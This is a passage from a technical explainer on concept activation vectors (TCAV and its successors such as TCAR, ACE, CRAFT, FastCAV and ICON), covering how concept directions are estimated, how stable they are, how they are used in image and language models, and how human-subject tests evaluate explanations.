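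This example also shows that the TCAV score can depend heavily on the exact direction of the CAV. In the last hidden layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If the CAV for grass tilts slightly towards cows, to (0.1, 0.995), the sensitivity of 2A becomes 0.2 and its TCAV score rises from 0 to 1.

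### Testing the score against chance

A linear classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of pictures, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. A meaningless direction is as likely to raise the class score as to lower it, so its TCAV scores should average 0.5. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average over the runs differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction that here halves the p-value threshold.

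In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras. The test rejected the vectors for "dotted", and among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

A concept can pass the test even if its score is close to 0.5. If 500 scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then t = 0.05 / (0.3/√500) = 3.7, which is easily significant. The test also varies only the random pictures, so if most of the grass pictures contain cows, every run will tilt the direction towards cows and the test will not detect this. The vectors can differ considerably from run to run, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) discusses, and vectors for related concepts often overlap.

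Kim and colleagues use this overlap to make finer comparisons with relative CAVs, which replace the random pictures with pictures of other concepts. For "striped", the counterexamples can be pictures of dotted and meshed textures. The classifier then cannot use what all textures have in common to separate the sets, so the direction shows whether a picture is more striped than dotted or meshed. A high score for a relative CAV means that moving towards the concept and away from the alternatives raises the class score, but it does not show that the concept matters by itself.

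### Zebras, fire engines, aprons and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues applied relative CAVs to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers. Stripes were important for identifying zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results match what most people would expect, so they mainly show that the method gives sensible answers.

The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although no training label concerned gender. The gradient shows that moving the activations towards "female" tends to raise the apron score. Measuring how often the network misses an apron on a man would require testing it on photographs of men wearing aprons.

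To test the dumbbell class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept. "Arms" was more important than the other concepts they tried, which is consistent with the synthesised images of dumbbells with arms attached. With TCAV, they found that small steps towards "arms" tend to raise the dumbbell score on real photographs of dumbbells. They also tested the method on networks trained on captioned pictures, where they could estimate the right answer, and on a model that grades eye disease.

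### Linear probes and the accuracy of a direction

The classifier in step 3 is a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) trace CAVs back to work on such probes by Guillaume Alain in 2016. A probe's accuracy measures only how well the property can be decoded from the activations, while TCAV also uses the gradient of the class score.

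Kim and colleagues used their classifiers' accuracy to estimate where a network learns each concept. Accuracy was high in every layer for simple concepts such as colours, and rose towards the later layers for people and objects. They treated these accuracies as lower bounds, because a layer may encode a concept in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. Texture concepts influenced class scores from earlier layers, whereas the influence of a concept for race on the class "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output.

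They measured accuracy on held-out pictures. This is essential in a layer with 100,352 axes, where a linear classifier can almost always separate 60 training pictures perfectly, even if the labels are random.

### Concepts that come in degrees

A CAV treats a concept as present or absent, but many concepts vary by degree. For example, pathologists who grade breast cancer look at the size and irregularity of cell nuclei. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the classifier with linear regression. They measured a property such as nucleus area in each image and fitted the vector v for which v · f(x) comes closest to the measurement. The vector points towards larger nuclei, and the sensitivity S has the same formula as before.

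They also replaced the TCAV score with

Br = R² × μ/σ,

where R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression explains, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. They then divided all the scores by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1. A concept that the layer does not encode linearly has a low R² and therefore a score near 0.

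Graziani and colleagues tested this on a network that separates tumour from healthy tissue. For the contrast of nuclear texture, the TCAV score was 0.75 and Br was 0.25. For a texture measure called correlation, the scores were 0.1 and −1, so higher correlation pushed the output towards "healthy". The regression was unstable for another measure, the Euler coefficient, and its vectors may have been random. The test of Br showed no effect for this measure (p = 1.0), whereas TCAV's test gave p = 0.01.

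Br uses the size of the sensitivities, but only relative to one another. If every sensitivity were ten times as large, μ/σ would stay the same. Br therefore measures how consistent an effect is and how well the layer encodes the concept, but not how strong the effect is.

### Concepts that no straight boundary separates

A classifier can separate its classes perfectly even when examples of a concept that several classes share are scattered across a layer's activation space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose that in a layer with two units the tigers lie at (1, 1), the zebras at (−1, −1), the lions at (1, −1) and the cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner of this square, so each class can be separated from the rest. But the striped animals occupy opposite corners, so no straight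 line separates them from the plain ones. The striped and plain animals also have the same average, (0, 0), so the difference between the averages is zero and gives no concept direction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar instead use a classifier with a curved boundary, which assigns a point to the concept if it lies close to concept examples. The points it accepts form a concept activation region. The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside this region. On networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, this classifier recognised concepts in new examples much more accurately than a linear one. The advantage was largest in the later layers, where having fewer units makes linear separation harder.

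They then compared both scores with the share of each class that shows the concept according to human labels:

| Task | Correlation of TCAR with the labels | Correlation of TCAV with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird species | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the relation between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does. Their comparison favours TCAR, however, because TCAR measures how often the concept appears in a class, while TCAV measures whether the class score rises along the concept's direction. TCAR's curved boundary better tests whether a concept can be decoded from the network's activations, but the TCAR score does not show whether the classifier uses the concept. In the cow photographs, where 45 of the 50 cows stand on meadows, the TCAR score of "cow" for grass would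 be 0.9 for any of the classifiers, including the one that ignores grass.

### Discovering concepts without choosing them first

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which finds candidate concepts in photographs. ACE cuts 50 photographs of a class into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to full size, runs the network on it and groups segments with similar activations. After removing outliers, it treats each group as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

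ACE found that the lettering on police vans was important to Inception-V3 and the asphalt under them was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photographs of basketball and found jerseys in 48. People could also see what the segments that ACE grouped together had in common. When 30 participants were asked to pick out the one segment of six that did not belong, they were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent of the time for hand-labelled ones.

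Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the concepts by altering the images. Removing the segments of the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had got right. They then pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network assigned more than 80 per cent of these images to the right class out of 1,000. These tests are stronger evidence than a TCAV score that the network uses the concepts, because the output itself changed. However, the altered images do not look like photographs, so the network may treat them differently.

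Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, identified several weaknesses in ACE. It fills the space around a segment with a uniform colour, which can affect the activations, and it discards information when it removes outliers. Each segment can also belong to only one group. CRAFT uses rectangular crops, which need no filling, and describes each crop as a mixture of concepts. If A is a table with one row of activations per crop, it looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

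A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. With the directions (2, 1) and (1, 1), for example, a crop with activations (5, 3) contains two parts of the first concept and one of the second. If people cannot make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops that contain the most of it and splits their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged several concepts into one.

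CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with the total Sobol index, because gradients in deep networks are noisy. To compute the index, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and measures how much of the variation in the class score comes from each concept, including its interactions with other concepts. The index covers large changes as well as small ones. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

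Researchers used CRAFT, which discovers concepts automatically, to examine a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 had classified as a shovel. The two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt and the trousers of people clearing snow. The researchers chose these names by interpreting image crops grouped by concept. Automatic discovery removes the need to choose concepts in advance, but someone still has to decide what each group of crops shows.

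### Directions from a phrase

Collecting pictures for hundreds of concepts is slow, and vectors trained on few pictures are often poor. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) derives the concept vector v from a phrase, such as "skyscraper", using CLIP. CLIP and the classifier have different activation spaces, so CLIP's own vector for the phrase can't be used directly. LG-CAV therefore takes a pool of images and uses CLIP to score each one's similarity to the phrase. It then adjusts v until the cosine similarity between v and the classifier's activations matches CLIP's score on each image as closely as possible.

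CLIP and the classifier produce similarities on different scales, so the method first rescales CLIP's values to the mean and spread expected in the classifier. If CLIP's values average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the classifier's average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a CLIP value of 0.30 becomes 0.70. Another refinement gives more weight to images with a stable relation to known examples of the concept, so it needs some labelled images.

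LG-CAV's vectors scored better than those of earlier methods on nine network architectures. But one of the two measures gives a higher score to a vector that aligns with the gradients of classes whose names resemble the concept's name. The measure is based on the assumption that the classifier relies on the concepts people would expect, so it is a poor test of whether the method would detect an unexpected link such as the one between "female" and "apron".

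Concept vectors can also be translated back into text. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) maps a classifier's vectors into CLIP's space and uses a language model to describe them. When tested on vectors for ImageNet classes, whose meanings were known, this method described the right class in over 92 per cent of cases for three models.

### Averages in place of a classifier

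Modern layers can have around a million axes, and the significance test requires hundreds of vectors per concept. FastCAV therefore replaces the linear classifier with a simple calculation. It takes the average activations of the concept pictures, subtracts the average of all the pictures and scales the result to length 1. When the concept and random sets are the same size, this gives the same direction as the difference of means, which is the concept average minus the random average.

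Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with support vector machines (SVMs), the usual linear classifiers for CAVs. On a ResNet-50, FastCAV took an average of 1.1 seconds per vector, compared with 135 seconds for the SVM. Across all the networks they timed, FastCAV was 46 times faster on average. Its accuracy on the ResNet-50 was 89 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the SVM, and accuracy was similarly close on the other networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for dumbbells.

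The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors averaged between 0.81 and 0.90, or angles of about 26 to 36 degrees. The vectors are close, since two random directions in spaces of this size are almost always near 90 degrees apart, but they are not interchangeable. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the two methods agree under certain conditions, one of which is that the activations within each set vary equally in all directions.

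The cow photographs violate this condition. In the collection of 45 cows on meadows, 5 cows on beaches, 5 empty meadows and 45 empty beaches, the pictures with grass average (3.6, 3) on units A and B, and those without grass average (0.4, 0). The difference is (3.2, 3), which points slightly more towards cows than towards grass. For the classifier with the score 2A, which ignores grass, this direction gives a TCAV score of 1. An SVM, which uses the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets, gives the direction (0, 1) and the correct score of 0. Using averages is therefore riskier when the concept pictures differ from the others in something besides the concept.

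FastCAV's speed allowed Schmalwasser and colleagues to compute vectors for dozens of textures after every pass through the training data while a ResNet-50 learned ImageNet. Accuracy for textures rose together with the network's accuracy on ImageNet, and both jumped when the training procedure reduced its step size. "Wave" was the easiest texture to decode in the first of the network's four blocks but ranked 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top in all four.

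### The same construction in language models

For language models, the examples are texts, and researchers often use the difference of means. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) gives the formula

v = average of f over texts with the concept − average of f over texts with a contrasting concept,

and applies it to 20 texts of each kind in Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers have 4,096 axes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses 243 texts of each kind for every concept and computes a separate direction for each layer. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), such a vector has two uses. Analysts can monitor how strongly a concept is active in new text, or add the vector to the activations to steer the model towards the concept.

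A single prompt can replace the set of concept texts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) derives vectors for 50 words by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recording the activations just before the reply, and subtracting the average activations for other words. The subtraction removes what all the prompts share, such as the form of the request. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* reads the activations at one token, whereas *Detecting the Disturbance* averages them over the whole prompt and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* uses every position from which the model predicts a word of the example text. Vectors for the same word may therefore differ between studies.

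*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends the single-prompt method to 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. The cosine similarity between pairs of vectors averages 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions. Many pairs of concepts must therefore overlap considerably or point in partly opposite directions, even though the average similarity is near zero.

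A transformer has a separate list of activations for every token, so an analyst must also decide which tokens to check for a concept. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that most tokens are unreliable. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that reads both images and text, a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror produced fairly high values along the vector for "person". On a dataset of labelled surfaces, even in the best layers, only about 40 per cent of the tokens that showed a concept scored higher than 98 per cent of the tokens from images without it.

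Most images with the concept nevertheless had at least one token with a very high value. Goldberg and colleagues therefore judged each image or text only by its strongest tokens. On a dataset of everyday photographs, this method reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. For emotions in text, it reached 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the average and 0.25 for asking the model. Detection got worse when they included tokens below roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of those that show the concept.

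They attribute the pattern to attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information. If an attention head (one of several parallel units) both detects a concept and writes it back along the same direction, it widens the gaps between tokens' values, especially between high ones. Switching off such heads reduced the gaps more than switching off random ones did. Monitoring that averages over a whole text can therefore miss a concept that is clearly present in a few tokens.

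A direction that represents a concept reliably may still differ from the one that drives the model's answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied tasks that language models pick up from examples in the prompt. They built function vectors from attention heads whose outputs change the answer when copied into another run, and concept vectors from heads whose outputs are similar for the same concept across question formats. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, whereas concept vectors were more stable across formats. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models represent concepts abstractly, but that different representations drive their performance on the tasks.

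## How concept directions vary when they are measured again

To compute a CAV, an analyst chooses concept pictures, random pictures, a layer and a method of fitting the vector. Changing one of these and recomputing the vector shows how much it and its TCAV score depend on that choice.

### New random examples

A concept's TCAV score can be 0.7 with one set of random pictures and 0.5 with the next, so Kim and colleagues average it over many runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* examines how many pictures and runs are enough. It keeps the concept pictures fixed, repeatedly draws N random ones, and measures variability as the sum of the variances of the vector's coordinates across draws. For logistic regression, a common linear classifier, the paper proves that this sum falls in proportion to 1/N when N is large, provided the vector converges.

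The paper's experiments cover images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. For each method of fitting the vector, it fits a curve of the form a/N + b to the measured variability. For texture concepts in one layer of a ResNet-50, these curves give the following values:

| Method | Variability at N = 10 | Variability at N = 300 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.735 | 0.035 | 5% |
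| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.126 | 14% |
| Linear SVM | 0.789 | 0.498 | 63% |

The paper describes the decline in variability as roughly 1/N for every method. An exact 1/N decline would leave 3 per cent, but in this layer the SVM, the default in the original TCAV software, keeps most of its variability.

The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling even as the concept vector becomes more stable, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose 50 of 100 zebra photographs have a clearly positive sensitivity to stripes and 30 have a clearly negative one. For the other 20, the gradient is at right angles to the direction the vector converges to as N grows, so a small error in the vector decides the sign. If these 20 gradients are alike, their signs all change together, and the score is 0.7 in about half the runs and 0.5 in the others, however large N is.

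Averaging over s independent runs divides the variance of the score by s. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.1 for one run to 0.02 for the average of 25. To get a stable TCAV score from a fixed supply of random pictures, the paper therefore recommends splitting them over many runs. To get a stable vector, for example for steering, it recommends using the difference of means with as many random pictures per run as possible. Neither approach corrects a vector that converges to the wrong limit, such as the grass vector that tilted towards cows.

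### The choice of pictures without the concept

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive the mean and covariance of the difference-of-means vector. If the concept pictures have average activations μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the other pictures have μ₀ and Σ₀, then

mean of v = μ₁ − μ₀, and covariance of v = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of pictures. If the total variance is 6 in each set, 30 pictures of each kind give a variability of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Raising the number of random pictures to 3,000 reduces it only to 0.202, because the contribution of the concept pictures stays the same. The 1/N law covers only the random pictures.

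The mean also depends on μ₀, so using a different kind of comparison picture changes the vector even with an unlimited supply of pictures. For example, daylight is part of the difference between meadows and kitchens, but mostly not of the difference between meadows and beaches. As a worst case, Schnoor and colleagues designed an attack on a ResNet-18 that manipulates the vector to push the sensitivities of three classes towards chosen signs. The attack works on activations, so it shows that manipulation is possible but does not measure the effect of an ordinary change of comparison pictures.

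Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and computed vectors for clinical features such as irregular streaks, using 70 images per concept. With random skin images as the comparison set, the classifiers behind the vectors were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60 to 75 per cent. The second comparison set also changes what the vector means. A vector that points from "no streaks" to "irregular streaks" may largely represent streaks of any kind.

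### Another probe dataset

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, replaced the whole probe dataset but kept the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They learned vectors for 32 concepts from the 19,733 labelled images of ADE20k, and again from the 10,103 images of Pascal. Both sets of vectors recognised the concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only 0.087, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. The most similar pair, for "ceiling", had a similarity of 0.267, and the pair for "rock" had a similarity of −0.024.

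The two collections show the same concepts in different surroundings. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

Network dissection is also sensitive to the dataset. Of 123 units that passed its threshold on both ADE20k and Pascal, 69 received very different labels, such as "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that these units are polysemantic, because the label from one dataset usually had an IoU below 0.04 on the other. A low IoU is weak evidence when the concept is rare in the dataset. A unit that responds to every horse and every pool table would still have a low IoU for "horse" in a dataset with few horses, because most of its mask would lie outside them.

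"Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" recommends a probe dataset similar to the network's training data and suggests a way to compare candidates. The analyst retrains only the network's last layer on the probe images, using the original network's predictions as the correct answers, and then measures how often the two versions agree. They agreed on 75.7 per cent of ADE20k's images and 63.7 per cent of Pascal's, so ADE20k is the better match, though it still differs considerably from the training data.

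### Accurate classifiers with poor directions

A classifier can recognise a concept perfectly while its weights point well away from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose that a concept adds 1 to unit x₁ and does nothing to unit x₂, and that some unrelated property of the picture, the noise, adds the same amount to both:

| Picture | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
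| With the concept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With the concept | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Without the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the concept | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A threshold on x₁ − x₂ separates the two kinds of picture perfectly, but no threshold on x₁ alone does. The classifier therefore learns weights proportional to (1, −1), using x₂ to cancel the noise. The concept moves the activations along (1, 0), 45 degrees away from the learned direction.

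The error carries over to the TCAV score. If the class score is −x₂, its gradient is (0, −1), so the sensitivity along the classifier's vector is positive on every picture and the TCAV score is 1, even though the concept never changes x₂ and so has no effect on the class score.

This may also explain part of the difference between the ADE20k and Pascal vectors. If noise affects x₁ and x₂ in one dataset but x₁ and a third unit, x₃, in another, the classifier learns (1, −1, 0) from the first and (1, 0, −1) from the second. The cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.5, although the concept acts along (1, 0, 0) in both datasets.

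The pattern-based CAV, which Pahde and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the vector that best predicts the activations from the label, rather than the label from the activations. Schnoor and colleagues show that for a concept that is either present or absent, this vector is the difference of the mean activations. They show the same for FastCAV, even if the sets with and without the concept differ in size. In the example, the pictures with the concept average (2.5, 1.5) and the others (1.5, 1.5), so the difference is (1, 0), which is the correct direction.

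The remedy works here because the noise is equally common in both sets, so it cancels out in the averages. It failed on the cow photographs, where cows and grass occur together, and an SVM did better there. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the other things that vary in the pictures are correlated with the concept.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested classifier-based and pattern-based vectors on networks that classify skin cancer. They trained one network on images without the dark border of a microscope lens, then inserted such borders into some of the melanoma images used to examine it. The TCAV scores for the border stayed high with both kinds of vector, although the network could not have learned to associate the border with melanoma. In a second test, they inserted a timestamp that no training image had contained, and measured its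 share of the total score over 18 artefacts and diagnoses. With classifier-based vectors, this share ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent as the correlation between timestamp and lens border changed. With pattern-based vectors it was steadier, at about 9 per cent, but this was still more than the 5.6 per cent an equal split would give, even though the network had not learned to use the timestamp.

### Other layers

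Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors v₁ and v₂ from two layers consistent if adding v₁ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one. If f computes the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's activations a, this means

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input.

Ordinary networks almost never satisfy this condition. If f replaces negative values with zero, adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the next layer's value by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves it at 0, so no single v₂ matches both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for smooth f, the condition requires f to consist of a linear part and a part that repeats exactly along v₁. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, even a v₂ optimised to match v₁ left an error. The ordinary vectors left larger errors than the optimised one but smaller errors than random vectors.

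Failing the strict requirement of an exact match matters because the TCAV scores sometimes disagree between layers too. In the ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity. The classifiers for stripes were over 96 per cent accurate in every layer tested, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one layer. In a network trained on artificial shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that vectors from different layers represent different components of the same concept.

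Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are by computing |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the average for random vectors. With four layers, this gives 1 if all agree, 0.5 if one disagrees and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50, and 0.84 for the network trained on shapes. Most scores therefore agree across layers, but for 14 per cent of the combinations in the ResNet-50 and 23 per cent in the other network, the value was 0.5 or less, which means at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. They recommend computing vectors for several layers, because testing only one would miss such conflicts.

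### The position of the concept in the image

If an analyst keeps the convolutional maps whole, the CAV has a separate weight for every channel at every position. The spatial norm of a position is the length of the part of the vector that belongs to that position. A layer with 14 by 14 maps has 196 spatial norms, which show where the vector is sensitive to the concept.

Nicolson and colleagues computed concept vectors from images with red shapes only on the left, only on the right or anywhere. When the shapes were all on one side, the vectors' norms were high on that side and close to zero on the other. When the shapes could be anywhere, the average norms were even, although single vectors could still favour one side. If every concept picture shows the object in the middle, the resulting vector can therefore represent "object in the middle" without the analyst noticing.

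Position-dependent concept vectors can be used to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for those on the right often did not differ from chance. The network's sensitivity to these concepts therefore depended on position, as the class requires. Spatial norms do not work for transformers, although Nicolson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that transformers also have position-dependent vectors.

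### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, the dataset of artificial shapes, to control which colours, shapes and textures occur together. They trained one network on each of three versions. In the first, all combinations were equally common, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, red and triangles occurred only together, and the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated vectors for a single concept. Vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had a negative similarity, so a vector for "red" also represents "not blue".

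When two concepts share a direction in this way, they are entangled, and a TCAV score for one includes the influence of the other. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in the first network. In the second, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading, because the network recognised every striped triangle among the 5,000 test images and so probably did not use colour. This shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still have raised the score. Every red shape in the second version is a triangle, so a network that counted red as extra evidence would make no mistakes on such images. Images of red striped squares would test this better.

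Ordinary correlations between concepts have the same effect. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties often appear together because most people with either are men. Suppose that, of 100 portraits, 40 show both, 5 only a beard, 5 only a necktie and 50 neither. One unit outputs 1 for a beard and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for neckties. The difference of means is then (1, 0.80) for "beard" and (0.80, 1) for "necktie". These vectors are only 13 degrees apart, even though each concept has its own unit.

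Orthogonalisation makes the vectors for different concepts perpendicular. Rane and colleagues cite a 2025 method of this kind by Erogullari and colleagues. The simplest version keeps the beard vector and subtracts from the necktie vector its component along the beard vector. In the example, the necktie vector becomes (−0.62, 0.78), which is at right angles to the beard vector but still 39 degrees from the necktie axis, on the other side. A beard now counts as evidence against a necktie, and the beard vector is no closer to its own axis. Turning both vectors by equal amounts until they are at right angles would recover the two axes, but only because the example is symmetrical.

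Orthogonalisation therefore assumes that the network's concept directions are at right angles, which can be false. The negative similarity between "red" and "blue" may reflect something the network has learned, which orthogonalisation would remove. In the third version of Elements, no image shows red without a triangle, so a method cannot learn separate vectors for the two from these images. Rane and colleagues object more generally that orthogonalisation treats one symptom, while the usual methods still analyse each concept in isolation, which they see as the underlying problem.

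### Analysing many concepts together

ICON decomposition, their alternative, measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains when all the concepts compete for it. It needs a set of images with labels for every concept and for the outcome, such as the diagnosis, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of units that have the largest covariance across the images. The outcome counts as one of the concepts.
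2. Subtract what this pair accounts for and repeat, until a new pair explains less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance.
3. For each pair, predict the weighted sum of units from the concepts, adding them one at a time in order of their weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it adds.
4. Add up each concept's credits as a share of the layer's variance, and report the rest as unexplained.

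The third step divides explained variance between correlated concepts. Suppose "beard" alone explains 40 per cent of the variance of one such sum, "necktie" alone explains 30 per cent and both together explain 42 per cent. If "beard" has the larger weight, it is credited with 40 per cent and "necktie" with the remaining 2. If "necktie" has the larger weight, it is credited with 30 per cent and "beard" with 12. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot determine which concept should get the shared part. They give it to the one with the larger weight to avoid false alarms, at the risk of missing a weaker concept that the network uses.

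They first tested ICON on artificial images, where they could calculate each concept's true share. They trained 90 networks and drew the concepts from a pool of 100, of which only 15 influenced the images. In the last hidden layer, ICON put 22 per cent of the total importance on the wrong concepts, compared with 39 per cent for the best of seven other methods. In the layer before, the figures were 34 and 52 per cent. When a concept had no influence of its own, raising its correlation with an influential concept from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the importance that linear classifiers gave it by 8 to 12, and the importance that ICON gave it by at most 1.2. Part of ICON's lead over CAVs and linear classifiers comes from the measure, because the true values and ICON's scores are shares of variance, while the scores from CAVs and linear classifiers are not.

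In the skin-cancer test, ICON gave the lens border less than 1 per cent of the importance given to all labelled concepts in the last two layers of the network trained without it. Rane and colleagues then trained nine more networks with the border in 10 to 90 per cent of the melanoma images. The border's share in the output rose to 43 per cent, and the networks' reliance on it rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points of accuracy. This comparison used images in which the border was only weakly correlated with melanoma (0.30). The choice of images still matters because, if the correlation were close to 1, the outcome label could absorb the border's share and hide a real shortcut.

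ICON needs more labels than a CAV, because every image must be labelled for every concept, but its accuracy levelled off at about 250 images in the simulations. Like a CAV, it assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. A large unexplained share of the variance can mean that the analyst left out a concept or that the encoding is not linear. ICON also observes the network without changing it, and a concept can account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the output, as the lens border did in the early layers of the network that had never learned to use it. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through several layers and confirming the result with a separate test.

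### What a significant TCAV score still establishes

The significance test varies only the random pictures, so a significant result applies only to the vectors fitted to one set of concept pictures, in one layer, against one kind of comparison picture. It supports the conclusion that small steps along those vectors raise the class score more often than they lower it, or lower it more often than they raise it if the average is below 0.5.

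The conclusion may not hold for the concept the vector is named after. In the portrait example, a classifier whose output depends only on neckties gets a TCAV score of 1 for "beard". Computing the TCAV score for "necktie" would reveal the problem, because it would also be 1. To find out which of the two affects the classifier's output, the analyst needs portraits that show one without the other.

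## Tests with people and with known answers

A good explanation of a unit should help people predict how the unit responds to images they have not seen. Researchers can test this by showing people the explanation, asking for predictions and counting how many are right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as

utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it).

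The second term matters because people often do better than chance without an explanation. In another kind of test, researchers build the right answer into the images or the network, then check whether an explanation recovers it.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict the activations of channels in GoogLeNet's hidden layers. Participants saw nine reference images that excite a channel strongly and nine that excite it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and chose the one that excites it more. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The reference images were either photographs or images synthesised with the method of *Feature Visualization*, and in a control condition there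 were none. Ten people took part in the first experiment:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% |
| Synthesised images | 82% |
| None | close to 50% |

The synthesised images therefore had a utility of about 0.3, compared with about 0.4 for the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline. People's correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, 91 per cent of answers were correct with photographs and 72 per cent with synthesised images. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that *Feature Visualization* had presented as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

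The samples were small, but larger online experiments found the same result, including one with several other networks. The test may seem to favour photographs unfairly, since the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. Synthesised images could still be better guides to unusual inputs, which the experiment did not include.

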